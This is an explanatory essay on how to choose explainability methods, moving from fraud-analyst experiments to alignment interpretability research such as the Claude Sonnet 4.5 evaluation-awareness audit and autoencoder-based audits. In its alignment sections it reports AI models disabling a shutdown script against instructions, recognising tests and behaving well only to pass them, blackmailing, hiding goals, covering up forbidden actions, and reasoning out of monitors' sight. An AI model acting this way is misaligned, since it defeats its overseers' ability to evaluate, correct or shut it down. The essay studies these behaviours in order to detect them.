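Testing explanations on a real task gives the strongest evidence because it tests the goal directly. Simplified tasks are cheaper and suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure. Formal measures are the cheapest, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think they work best once studies with people have validated them. For example, counting the features in an explanation is a sensible test only if someone has shown that people cope better with shorter explanations.

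Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe how such tests could guide choice. They imagine a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well people did the task with that method. With enough cells filled in, an algorithm could find groups of similar tasks and predict which methods would suit a new one. They suspect that tasks differ in how much time and knowledge people have, and in whether people need local or global explanations. Experiments could refute the hypothesis that the local/global distinction matters.

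### From a goal to a method

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) gives the position a philosophical basis. It borrows from epistemology the principle that people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers their end. In XAI, the end depends on what needs explaining (the topic), who needs the explanation (the stakeholder) and why (the goal). These three determine which methods (instruments) are suitable, and stating them more precisely leaves fewer methods to choose from.

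Knowing the stakeholder is not enough to choose a method. A loan applicant who knows no machine learning probably needs a simple account of why the application was refused. An applicant interested in machine learning may also want to know how the model works inside, which is a different topic and needs a different method.

Whether a counterfactual is suitable depends on the user's goal. Buchholz thinks counterfactuals suit an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, but not one who wants to get a loan next time. The second judgement rests on Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's argument that counterfactuals ignore how one change causes others. Suppose the bank says that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant changes jobs to earn that much, and the bank refuses again because its model also rewards years with the same employer. This weakens the case for giving refused applicants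 counterfactuals, though a bank could avoid the worst outcomes by stating what else has to stay the same.

This kind of reasoning can rule out methods, but it seldom narrows the choice to one. Buchholz accepts that several methods will usually fit, however precisely someone states the topic and stakeholder. For example, either LIME or SHAP could be used to explain to an applicant what counted against their application. The principle recommends whichever furthers that end, but someone still has to find out which one does.

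### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test, called XAI Test, at a company that checks online payments for fraud. A model gives each payment a risk score, and analysts decide the cases where the model is unsure. In the test, three professional analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation.

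The explanations came from three feature attribution methods: LIME, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP, the last two designed for tree-based models. All three used the same format, a list of the six most important features coloured red or green, so any difference in the results should come from the content of the explanations, not their appearance.

| Information shown | Transactions | Accuracy | Average time |
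|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |

The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. The score saved them about 15 seconds per transaction, but their accuracy fell to roughly chance on a sample the researchers had chosen so that half the transactions were fraudulent. Accuracy was higher with explanations than with the score alone, but still lower than with only the data.

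None of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. The researchers had chosen sample sizes that could detect a difference of about 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The test found some differences between the methods. Analysts decided significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with the other two, and they gave LIME the lowest ratings for helping them decide quickly. LIME's explanations were repetitive. They drew on only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of them. The labels "local", "post-hoc" and "feature attribution" apply to all three methods, so no one could have predicted these differences from the labels. But the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy, and a company that cared mainly about accuracy would have had reason not to show its analysts any scores or explanations.

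### The same analysts and a different verdict

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), some of whom had worked on this experiment, thought it was too unlike the analysts' real work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, they repeated it with the same three analysts, using transactions the analysts had not seen before. This time 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the real review queue, and analysts could pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

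The researchers also measured success in money. Based on the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts, they estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the transaction. Blocking a genuine purchase costs 0.8 times its value, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much. They called the resulting measure percent dollar regret:

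$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8B + 3M}{4G}$$

Here $B$ is the value of the genuine purchases that analysts blocked, $M$ the value of the frauds they missed, and $G$ the value of all genuine purchases. The 4 is there because each genuine purchase counts once for itself and three times for the future purchases it leads to.

Two new conditions, each with 500 transactions, worked like placebos in a drug trial. The explanations listed random features in one condition and irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp, in the other.

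| Information shown | Regret | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% |

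The score now made analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Analysts still felt more confident with the real ones. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% when they saw only the data and the score, but they passed on just as many cases.

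The choice of measure matters a great deal. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret, although neither difference was significant. An analyst who approved every transaction would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. But if all the transactions had the same value, approving everything would have produced a regret of about 13%, worse than any result in the table.

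Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the new conclusion mainly to the realistic fraud rate and the better measure. Analysts who expect little fraud may do badly when half the cases are fraudulent. But the two experiments' findings about explanations differ less than this account suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain in accuracy from explanations as statistically significant, while Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. Neither team found a reliable gain over the score alone. The experiments differed in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which change was responsible.

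The second experiment has its own weaknesses. The analysts saw SHAP first and the placebos last, so they may have become better at ignoring explanations. Unlike at work, they got no feedback on their decisions, and they might have learned to use explanations well over a longer period. In interviews, they said they wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their team's past decisions, which none of the methods showed.

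Even so, I think the results give this retailer reason to show the score without these explanations until there is evidence that a different kind helps.

### Reliance, comprehension and trust

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded people's answers after they saw the AI's prediction and again after they saw the explanation, to separate the effects of the two. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after people saw the explanation. In theory, explanations should be most useful when the AI is wrong, because they give people a chance to notice the mistake. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The data are too imprecise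 to rule out a modest benefit in either case.

Explanations can also make people follow an AI more without making them better at judging when to follow it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied 95 people who judged tutors' responses to students, and found that written explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting the relevant words did not increase over-reliance. An explanation's format may therefore affect decisions more than its place at the bottom of most taxonomies suggests.

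Persuasive explanations did not help more people outperform the AI in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions, 30% were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw a neutral explanation and lower among those who also saw a persuasive one.

Concept-based explanations had a better result. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) concludes that they helped people make more accurate decisions. Experts who saw concepts and could correct them reached 75% accuracy, and those who also had heat maps reached 81.7%. However, being able to correct concepts did not significantly improve accuracy by itself and sometimes led to over-trust. Among lay people, a more accurate model made the biggest difference.

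The best evidence that the goal matters comes from the loan-approval studies in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mostly because they noticed the bias. To test whether this relationship was causal, the researchers changed the displays and the models separately. Trust rose when they made the model fairer, and also when they left the bias in place but changed the display so that people noticed it less.

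Many practitioners use explanations to increase trust. A bank that chose an explanation for this purpose could end up with the one that best hides discrimination, while a regulator who wanted people to notice discrimination would choose one that exposes it. The bank and the regulator want different things, so no property of the explanations could settle which is better.

### Goals and measures multiply too

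Starting from a goal does not get rid of long lists. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced XAI methods at major conferences. About a third of the papers evaluated their methods only with examples that looked convincing, and a fifth tested them on users. To encourage better practice, Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation:

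- Six concern content. The explanation should be correct, complete, consistent for identical inputs and similar for similar inputs. It should also address why something else did not happen, and use concepts that people understand.
- Three concern presentation: the explanation's size, its format, and whether it includes a measure of confidence.
- Three concern the user: how relevant the explanation is to the user's needs, how well it fits what the user already believes, and whether the user can influence it.

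Some of these properties conflict. A complete explanation may be too long, and a correct explanation of a bad model will contradict what a sensible user believes. A bank still has to decide which properties matter to its applicants, as it would with Sokol and Flach's 36-entry fact sheets.

Lists of stakeholders have the same naming problem as lists of methods. Buchholz borrows a scheme that separates people who operate a system from people who make decisions with its help, and finds that the "users" in the original LIME paper could belong to either group. Dhar and colleagues' framework divides stakeholders into four groups, with different boundaries.

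Defenders of the goal-driven position can reply that nobody has to agree on a universal list of goals. The fraud experiments needed only one retailer's goal and one group of analysts. A shared classification of goals is necessary only for applying the results elsewhere.

A more serious problem is that formal measures of the same property can disagree. Moshkovitz and colleagues point to three tests of faithfulness for heat maps. One, from Adebayo and colleagues, randomizes the model's weights, another alters the highlighted parts of the input, and a third retrains the model without those parts. These test different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

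*DocXEval* (2026) compared how several faithfulness measures rank explanation methods for models that read documents. One measure correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two did not correlate with any of the rest. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that a method can score high mostly because it works like the measure, and gives LIME as a method that may benefit in this way.

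*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) suggests that whether an explanation is faithful depends on what people take it to claim about the model. In the two-feature credit score, for instance, the gradient is accurate as a claim about small changes but wrong as a claim about where the applicant's points came from, so two measures that test these claims should disagree.

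Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating every automated measure as a hypothesis. Researchers would check whether explanations with higher scores help people do a particular task better, and use the measure in place of testing people on that task only if they do.

Measures of success on a task can also disagree, as accuracy and regret did for LIME. But this disagreement is easier to settle, because the retailer can decide how much a missed fraud matters. No one has similar authority to decide which measure of faithfulness matters most for every use.

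### Cost and transfer

Studies with people take time and money, and critics doubt that the results are always worth it. Nauta and colleagues collect several of the critics' arguments. Users may prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, and so rate a method poorly when it reveals that a model works in an unexpected way. Small changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, more than anyone could test on people. Paterakis and colleagues add that user studies often give inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance.

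The first of these arguments applies mainly to studies that ask people which explanation they like. The fraud analysts preferred the real explanations to the placebos, but this preference made no difference to their measured decisions.

Testing explanations on simplified tasks takes fewer resources, but the results can be misleading. In one common task, people use an explanation to predict a model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at this task did not predict whether the explanations helped with real decisions.

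Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether a task leaves room for improvement before recruiting anyone. They calculate

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

where $R_X$ is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the features of each case, and $R_\varnothing$ is the score of one who knows only how common each outcome is and so always takes the same action. An explanation calculated from the features and the prediction cannot tell the ideal decision-maker anything new. It can only help real people make better use of information they already have, and $\Delta$ limits how much they can gain. If $\Delta$ is small, no explanation will help much, so a user study is probably not worth running.

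In an example about whether to order a biopsy, based on hospital records and chest X-rays, $\Delta$ was about 0.12, or a quarter of the uninformed score, so there was room for explanations to help. Guo and colleagues also measured how much each explanation revealed about the disease on its own. Examples of similar patients revealed more than LIME or SHAP, but Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match how useful the explanations are in practice. The limit can also fail if a doctor knows something about the patient that is not in the records. The calculation is therefore more useful for ruling out unpromising tasks than for choosing a method.

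A realistic test can be cheap for a company that already employs analysts and can look up which payments were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues' analysts reviewed 3,500 transactions, which would take about 60 hours at the reported average times.

Testing is harder for the bank, which might have to wait a year to learn whether refused applicants eventually got loans. In the meantime, it could give volunteers refused applications with different kinds of explanation, ask them to choose a realistic change, and submit the changed applications to the supplier's model. This is close to the applicant's real task, though it would miss the side effects that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera worry about.

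Asking experts takes even less effort. *The explanation dialogues* reports questionnaires from nine legal experts and interviews with six about explanations of a credit decision. The experts judged compliance with EU data-protection law largely by whether an explanation would let applicants exercise their rights. They found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied. This is a useful warning to the bank, but it does not show what real applicants would do with the explanations.

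It is also unclear how far any of these results apply elsewhere. The two fraud experiments produced different results about the risk score, even though they used the same analysts and the same kind of transactions, so a bank has little reason to assume either result applies to its letters to applicants.

Doshi-Velez and Kim reply that a large enough table of tasks and methods would show which similarities between tasks matter. They admit that the table would be expensive, because each cell needs an experiment on a real application. Amarasinghe and colleagues reply more modestly that other researchers can reuse the design of their experiment even if the results do not carry over. They also want researchers to develop methods for specific uses instead of general-purpose methods.

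These are good replies for organisations that can run their own experiments, but the rest still have to rely on taxonomies, selection guides and other people's results.

### Foundations before more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what they are for or how to judge them. They want researchers to prioritize definitions, the properties that explanations need, sound evaluation and practical use over new methods. They do not want work on new methods to stop altogether, and they exempt research that studies model internals mainly for scientific understanding.

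On this view, the value of a test depends on the claim it tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram but adds nothing to what the radiologist has already seen. The map could pass a test of faithfulness and still not help with the diagnosis or the next step. They therefore want researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, and to make claims that an experiment could refute, such as "This method helps radiologists decide whether to order a biopsy." The claim "This method makes the model more transparent" is too vague to test.

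Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that many existing methods are too flawed to build foundations on, so researchers should discard them and try new ones. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that quick, informal work on methods can help practitioners sooner. They accept that it can, but expect clear principles to prevent more wasted effort in the long run.

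The fraud experiments support only part of this argument. A poor definition of success did make the first experiment less useful, and a better definition showed that higher accuracy does not necessarily save the retailer money. But Amarasinghe and colleagues did not need the field to agree on what an explanation is, because they could find out what a missed fraud costs, partly by asking the analysts. An organisation with a clear task can do the same now.

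Shared definitions matter more when combining results. To fill in Doshi-Velez and Kim's table, researchers studying fraud, medicine and lending would have to describe their tasks in the same terms, which would require a taxonomy of tasks.

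## What guides the choice of method in alignment research?

The retailer in the fraud experiments could test explanations on its analysts' real work. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, usually can't do this, because the systems they worry about most don't exist yet. They have to test methods on today's models and judge how well the results apply to later ones.

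Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published the most detailed advice on choosing a method, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025. The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It dropped that aim partly because progress had been disappointing, and partly because most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters. That behaviour tends to involve large models, long chains of written reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments.

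### From a distant goal to a simple method

The procedure starts from a distant goal. This team's goal is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, to turn out well. Researchers then pick a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a North Star, and a proxy task they can measure on current models. They choose a method only after these steps, and they try the simplest ones first.

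| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Distant goal | Be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are |
| Stepping-stone goal | Stop models acting differently when someone tests them |
| Proxy task | Take a current model that acts differently in tests, and suppress the effect |
| Method | Try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's reasoning before anything more complicated |

A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the stepping-stone goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

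Proxy tasks can also measure understanding. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. A single falsifiable prediction can be enough, for example that a particular small change to the prompt will stop a model from deceiving the user. The team does not want researchers to state their evidence only in the field's own terms. Finding a sparse autoencoder feature that seems to represent tests is weaker evidence than finding that a vector built from test-related prompts changes how often the model attempts blackmail.

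The team's main example of starting simple is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving a series of maths problems on a computer, the model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Methods that use a model's internals take a lot of resources to apply to a model of this size, so the researchers read its written reasoning first. The model appeared confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority. The model then always complied, and they investigated no further. On most taxonomies this would not count as mechanistic interpretability, but changing the prompt was a causal test of the explanation, and the result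 supported it.

The explanation does not cover every model. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind speculates that models specialised for coding may be drawn to anything that looks like a coding puzzle, but the team could not investigate because the models are closed.

More complicated methods are acceptable if they outperform the standard ones. When the standard methods fail on a proxy task, researchers should work out why, improve them, and compare the improved versions with the originals. The team says that researchers, including its own members, are too fond of elaborate techniques, which also have more settings to adjust and more places for bugs.

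### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's central example nearly matches the problem of the suspicious test result. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

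Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to reduce this recognition. In the simplest case, the vector $v$ is the difference between the activations $a$ on a test-like prompt and on a matching ordinary one, and the researchers subtract some multiple $\alpha$ of it:

$$v = a(\text{test}) - a(\text{ordinary}), \qquad a' = a - \alpha v$$

Subtracting the vector raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind researchers say that in 2024 they would have predicted the opposite, because they expected sparse autoencoders to make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as "this is a test". Nanda (2025) draws the same lesson from the audit in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

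Better test data, the obvious alternative, is often enough for other problems, but realistic tests are hard to write for a model that checks for signs of a test. Sonnet 4.5 could also detect text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce such tests.

The 8% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, so complete suppression might have revealed more misbehaviour. But the vector might also have included concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the steering itself would have caused some of the 8%. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. An audit team could do so by applying the same vector in situations that the model already takes to be real. If misbehaviour rose there too, a side effect would be the likelier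 explanation.

It is also unclear which concept the vector represented. The DeepMind researchers think today's alignment tests are highly contrived, and ask whether the model was recognising fictional scenarios in general rather than tests in particular.

Choosing among vectors was harder than the formula suggests. Lindsey's team found several that completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Picking the vector that produced the most blackmail would have been a mistake, because the team would have been selecting for the result it was trying to measure. It is safer to choose a vector by how well it suppresses recognition of a test and treat the rate of misbehaviour as a separate outcome. But several vectors met this criterion, so the researchers had to investigate what each one was doing.

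The project also began without a proxy task. Someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model blackmailed more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. In another project, his colleagues spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that corresponded to the model's assistant persona. They could then test whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to manipulate.

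In Google DeepMind's version of its procedure for exploratory work like this, researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then look for a proxy task that confirms what they have found. If they can't find one, they move on. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work with looser limits because the team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which usually have something interesting to discover. That is plausible, but it means the best example of the procedure came from people who mostly did not follow it.

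### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it measured progress badly. A common version of the method learns features $f$ that minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where $x$ is an activation and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it from the features. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time. Researchers compared designs by how well they traded one against the other. A better score showed that a design reconstructed activations more accurately, but not what anybody could do with it.

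Even the reconstruction scores were hard to interpret. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with their reconstruction usually makes its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying a circuit made of these features requires replacing activations at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

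Many papers made the damage look small. They reported the proportion of the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) that the autoencoder recovered, compared with setting the layer's activations to zero:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, the autoencoder raises it to 2.5, and zeroing the layer raises it to 12. The autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss, but the missing 5% could represent most of the training, because models need far more computation to get from 2.5 to 2.0 than to make the same improvement at a higher loss. Nanda replied to Bushnaq that converting loss into computation is difficult, and that the field did not know how to evaluate sparse autoencoders. He guessed that they could be useful anyway.

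Practical tasks gave clearer answers. These are the results that Google DeepMind cites.

| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Classifying inputs unlike the training data | Mostly no better than ordinary probes |
| Unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) | Poorly |
| Suppressing test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 | No better than a simple steering vector |
| Detecting personal information in text | Better in one study, but not on English-only data |
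| Discovering unexpected things inside a model | Well |

In the first result, a classifier built from a few understandable features generally did not cope better with unfamiliar data. The team had predicted that it would, because such a classifier ought to rely on the concept itself and not on quirks of the training examples.

The successes came when researchers did not know in advance what to look for. In a project on why language models make up facts, researchers came across features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew about, and others only for those it did not. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have admitted not knowing, or say it did not know the answer to an easy question. The researchers did not use refusals to find the features, so the effect is harder to dismiss as something they had built in.

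The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are powerful tools for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. The audit team already suspects test recognition, so this reasoning favours a probe or a steering vector. Sparse autoencoders would make more sense if the audit team only had a feeling that something was wrong with the model, although the features they find can depend on the random seed.

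This evidence covers particular autoencoders on particular tasks, and a new design could do better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the list of features with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers train them together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

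Anthropic used these autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the autoencoders outperformed the baseline methods and could succeed even without the model's training data.

The last detail matters because the earlier hidden-goal experiment had a weakness. Google DeepMind points out that the researchers in that experiment had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so parts of the task amounted to a sophisticated text search. Auditors of a real model might have no such documents to find.

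Reconstruction was a poor measure of how useful sparse autoencoders were, but it worked as a training objective for natural language autoencoders, which then did well on a practical task. However, the training does not reward descriptions for being true, and a fluent description is easy to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and the audit team would need to do the same.

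### Judging research by what people can do with it

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader standard. It calls interpretability research actionable if it produces insights about a model that lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability.

Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from a remark that the results "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action helps. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 scores highly on both. Proposals for checking scientific models before people trust their predictions can be concrete but untested. Early work showing that some layers of a language model act as a kind of memory scores low on both because it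 recommended no particular action, though it later inspired methods for editing facts stored in a model.

These dimensions describe studies rather than methods. For example, a team could use a sparse autoencoder to list interesting features in one study and to detect a dangerous behaviour before a model's release in another.

The same paper has a checklist for researchers. An audit team could use it like this:

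1. Define a clear goal. The team wants to know whether recognising a test changes how the model behaves.
2. Identify the audience, which here is the people who decide whether to release the model.
3. Propose a concrete action, such as delaying the release if misbehaviour rises above an agreed level when the team suppresses test recognition.
4. Validate it empirically by running the tests with and without the steering vector.
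5. Evaluate it in realistic settings, which means using the model that the company plans to release and tasks like those it will do.
6. Use actionability as the measure of success.

The last step is to check the method against four requirements. It should beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across models and random seeds, give explanations that are useful to the audience, and change the target behaviour without harming other abilities. If the steering vector also made the model worse at following instructions, for example, the audit team could not tell whether a bad action came from misalignment or just incompetence.

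Orgad and colleagues consider it a major limitation that researchers currently compare interpretability methods only with one another. They cite AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that also tests ordinary alternatives. In its tests, prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models.

Steering did well in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, unlike in AxBench, but the tasks were different. Prompting is a good way to get a model to do something, but telling a model that a scenario is real may not convince it if it suspects a test. Fine-tuning requires realistic data, which is hard to produce. An audit team that read AxBench as a ranking of methods might have rejected steering, the method that worked.

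A second benchmark, MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, compares interpretability methods on two separate jobs: finding the circuit that performs a task, and finding where a network represents a particular causal variable, such as the digit it will carry in a sum. Orgad and colleagues say researchers previously had no common way to compare methods for either job. Keeping the jobs separate is sensible because a method that finds the right circuit may not reveal what each part of it represents. The audit team mostly needs methods for the second job, since it wants to know where the model represents "this is a test".

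Such comparisons have not yet changed the field's habits much. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Nobody knows the figure for an ordinary conference, where authors have less reason to think about actionability.

Orgad and colleagues and the DeepMind team agree that practical tests are needed but disagree about which goals count. In one study that Orgad and colleagues praise, researchers used influence functions to find harmful examples in a robot's training data, and achieved record performance with only 33% of the data. That result is clearly actionable, but better robots do not obviously advance DeepMind's goal of making AGI go well. Some safety researchers even object that interpretability research that improves performance may speed up dangerous capabilities. People who agree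 about how a method works, and how well, can therefore still disagree about whether it is a good choice.

### Do the goals or the categories do the work?

Barez and colleagues organise research on mechanistic interpretability into six orientations, which they describe by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs:

| Orientation | Aim |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make safety interventions that succeed on proxy tasks |
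| Ambitious | Understand a model's mechanisms completely |
| Developmental | Describe how models learn |
| Across time | Understand what causes a model's behaviours |
| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves |
| Automated | Use automation to make discoveries on a larger scale |

This is closer to a choice of goal than the taxonomies of methods are, but one project can fit several of the six. The first two set different standards of success, the next two concern different questions, and the last two are ways of doing the work. The audits with natural language autoencoders were pragmatic because they served a safety task. They were also introspective in a sense, because a copy of the model described the model's own activations. The benchmark version was automated as well.

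A researcher's orientation helps settle what would count as success, but it rules out few methods. A researcher with ambitious aims might use a sparse autoencoder to break a whole network into parts, while a pragmatic one might use the same autoencoder to look for surprises in an audit. A large reconstruction error is a serious failure for someone who wants a complete account of the network, but it may not matter to an auditor who has already found a model's hidden goal.

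Google DeepMind's small taxonomy sorts work by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding.

| | Aims at understanding | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability | Steering Sonnet 4.5 in its audit |
| Does not use internals | Reading Gemini's reasoning about shutdown | Ordinary machine learning |

The taxonomy is meant to widen the team's scope, not to guide the choice of method. The team now works in every cell except the last, and says it is the wrong question to ask whether any of this work counts as mechanistic interpretability. It used to believe that methods using a model's internals were inherently more rigorous than those that don't, but now thinks that both kinds can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to falsify hypotheses and combining several sources of evidence.

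This advice is therefore based mainly on goals, though some of the older axes still matter. The rule "Use sparse autoencoders for discovery and labelled data for known concepts" relies on the supervised axis. Access and resources also mattered when the team read Gemini's reasoning first, partly because methods that need internals took a lot of resources to run on such a large model.

Researchers could not have worked out the rule about sparse autoencoders from the label "unsupervised" alone. They learned from failures on classification, unlearning and steering that doing without labelled examples helps little when a researcher already has a concept in mind. They also can't safely apply the rule to every unsupervised method, because natural language autoencoders may do well at tasks where sparse autoencoders did not.

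What a project contributes helps determine how to test it, though not necessarily which method to use. If the contribution is a better way to solve a type of problem, Google DeepMind considers a comparison with baseline methods crucial. If it is an insight into a model, the researchers mainly need to show that the insight leads to correct predictions. For example, the team studied how training in reasoning changes a language model, and suspected that the original model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. It tested this by having the original model write the text while the trained one only signalled when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. It did not matter much whether another method of comparing the two models would have led to the same idea.

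### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after the DeepMind post, Anthropic announced a similar change. Its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues to do basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

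Claude and other AI systems have caused real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation influenced it. They do not need a proxy task, because explaining the incident is the goal. They still need a way to check their answer, such as rerunning the situation without the feature they suspect to see whether the model still misbehaves.

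Lindsey reports growing concern that people will be less able to monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which matters for the advice to start with simple methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

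The investigation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown was quick because the model wrote down its confusion. If a model reasoned the same way without writing it down, investigators would have much less to read and might need probes or other methods that inspect activations. Researchers can still start with the simple method, as long as they notice when it fails. But it may fail unnoticed, because reasoning that doesn't mention a test looks the same whether the model is unaware of the test or just doesn't write about it.

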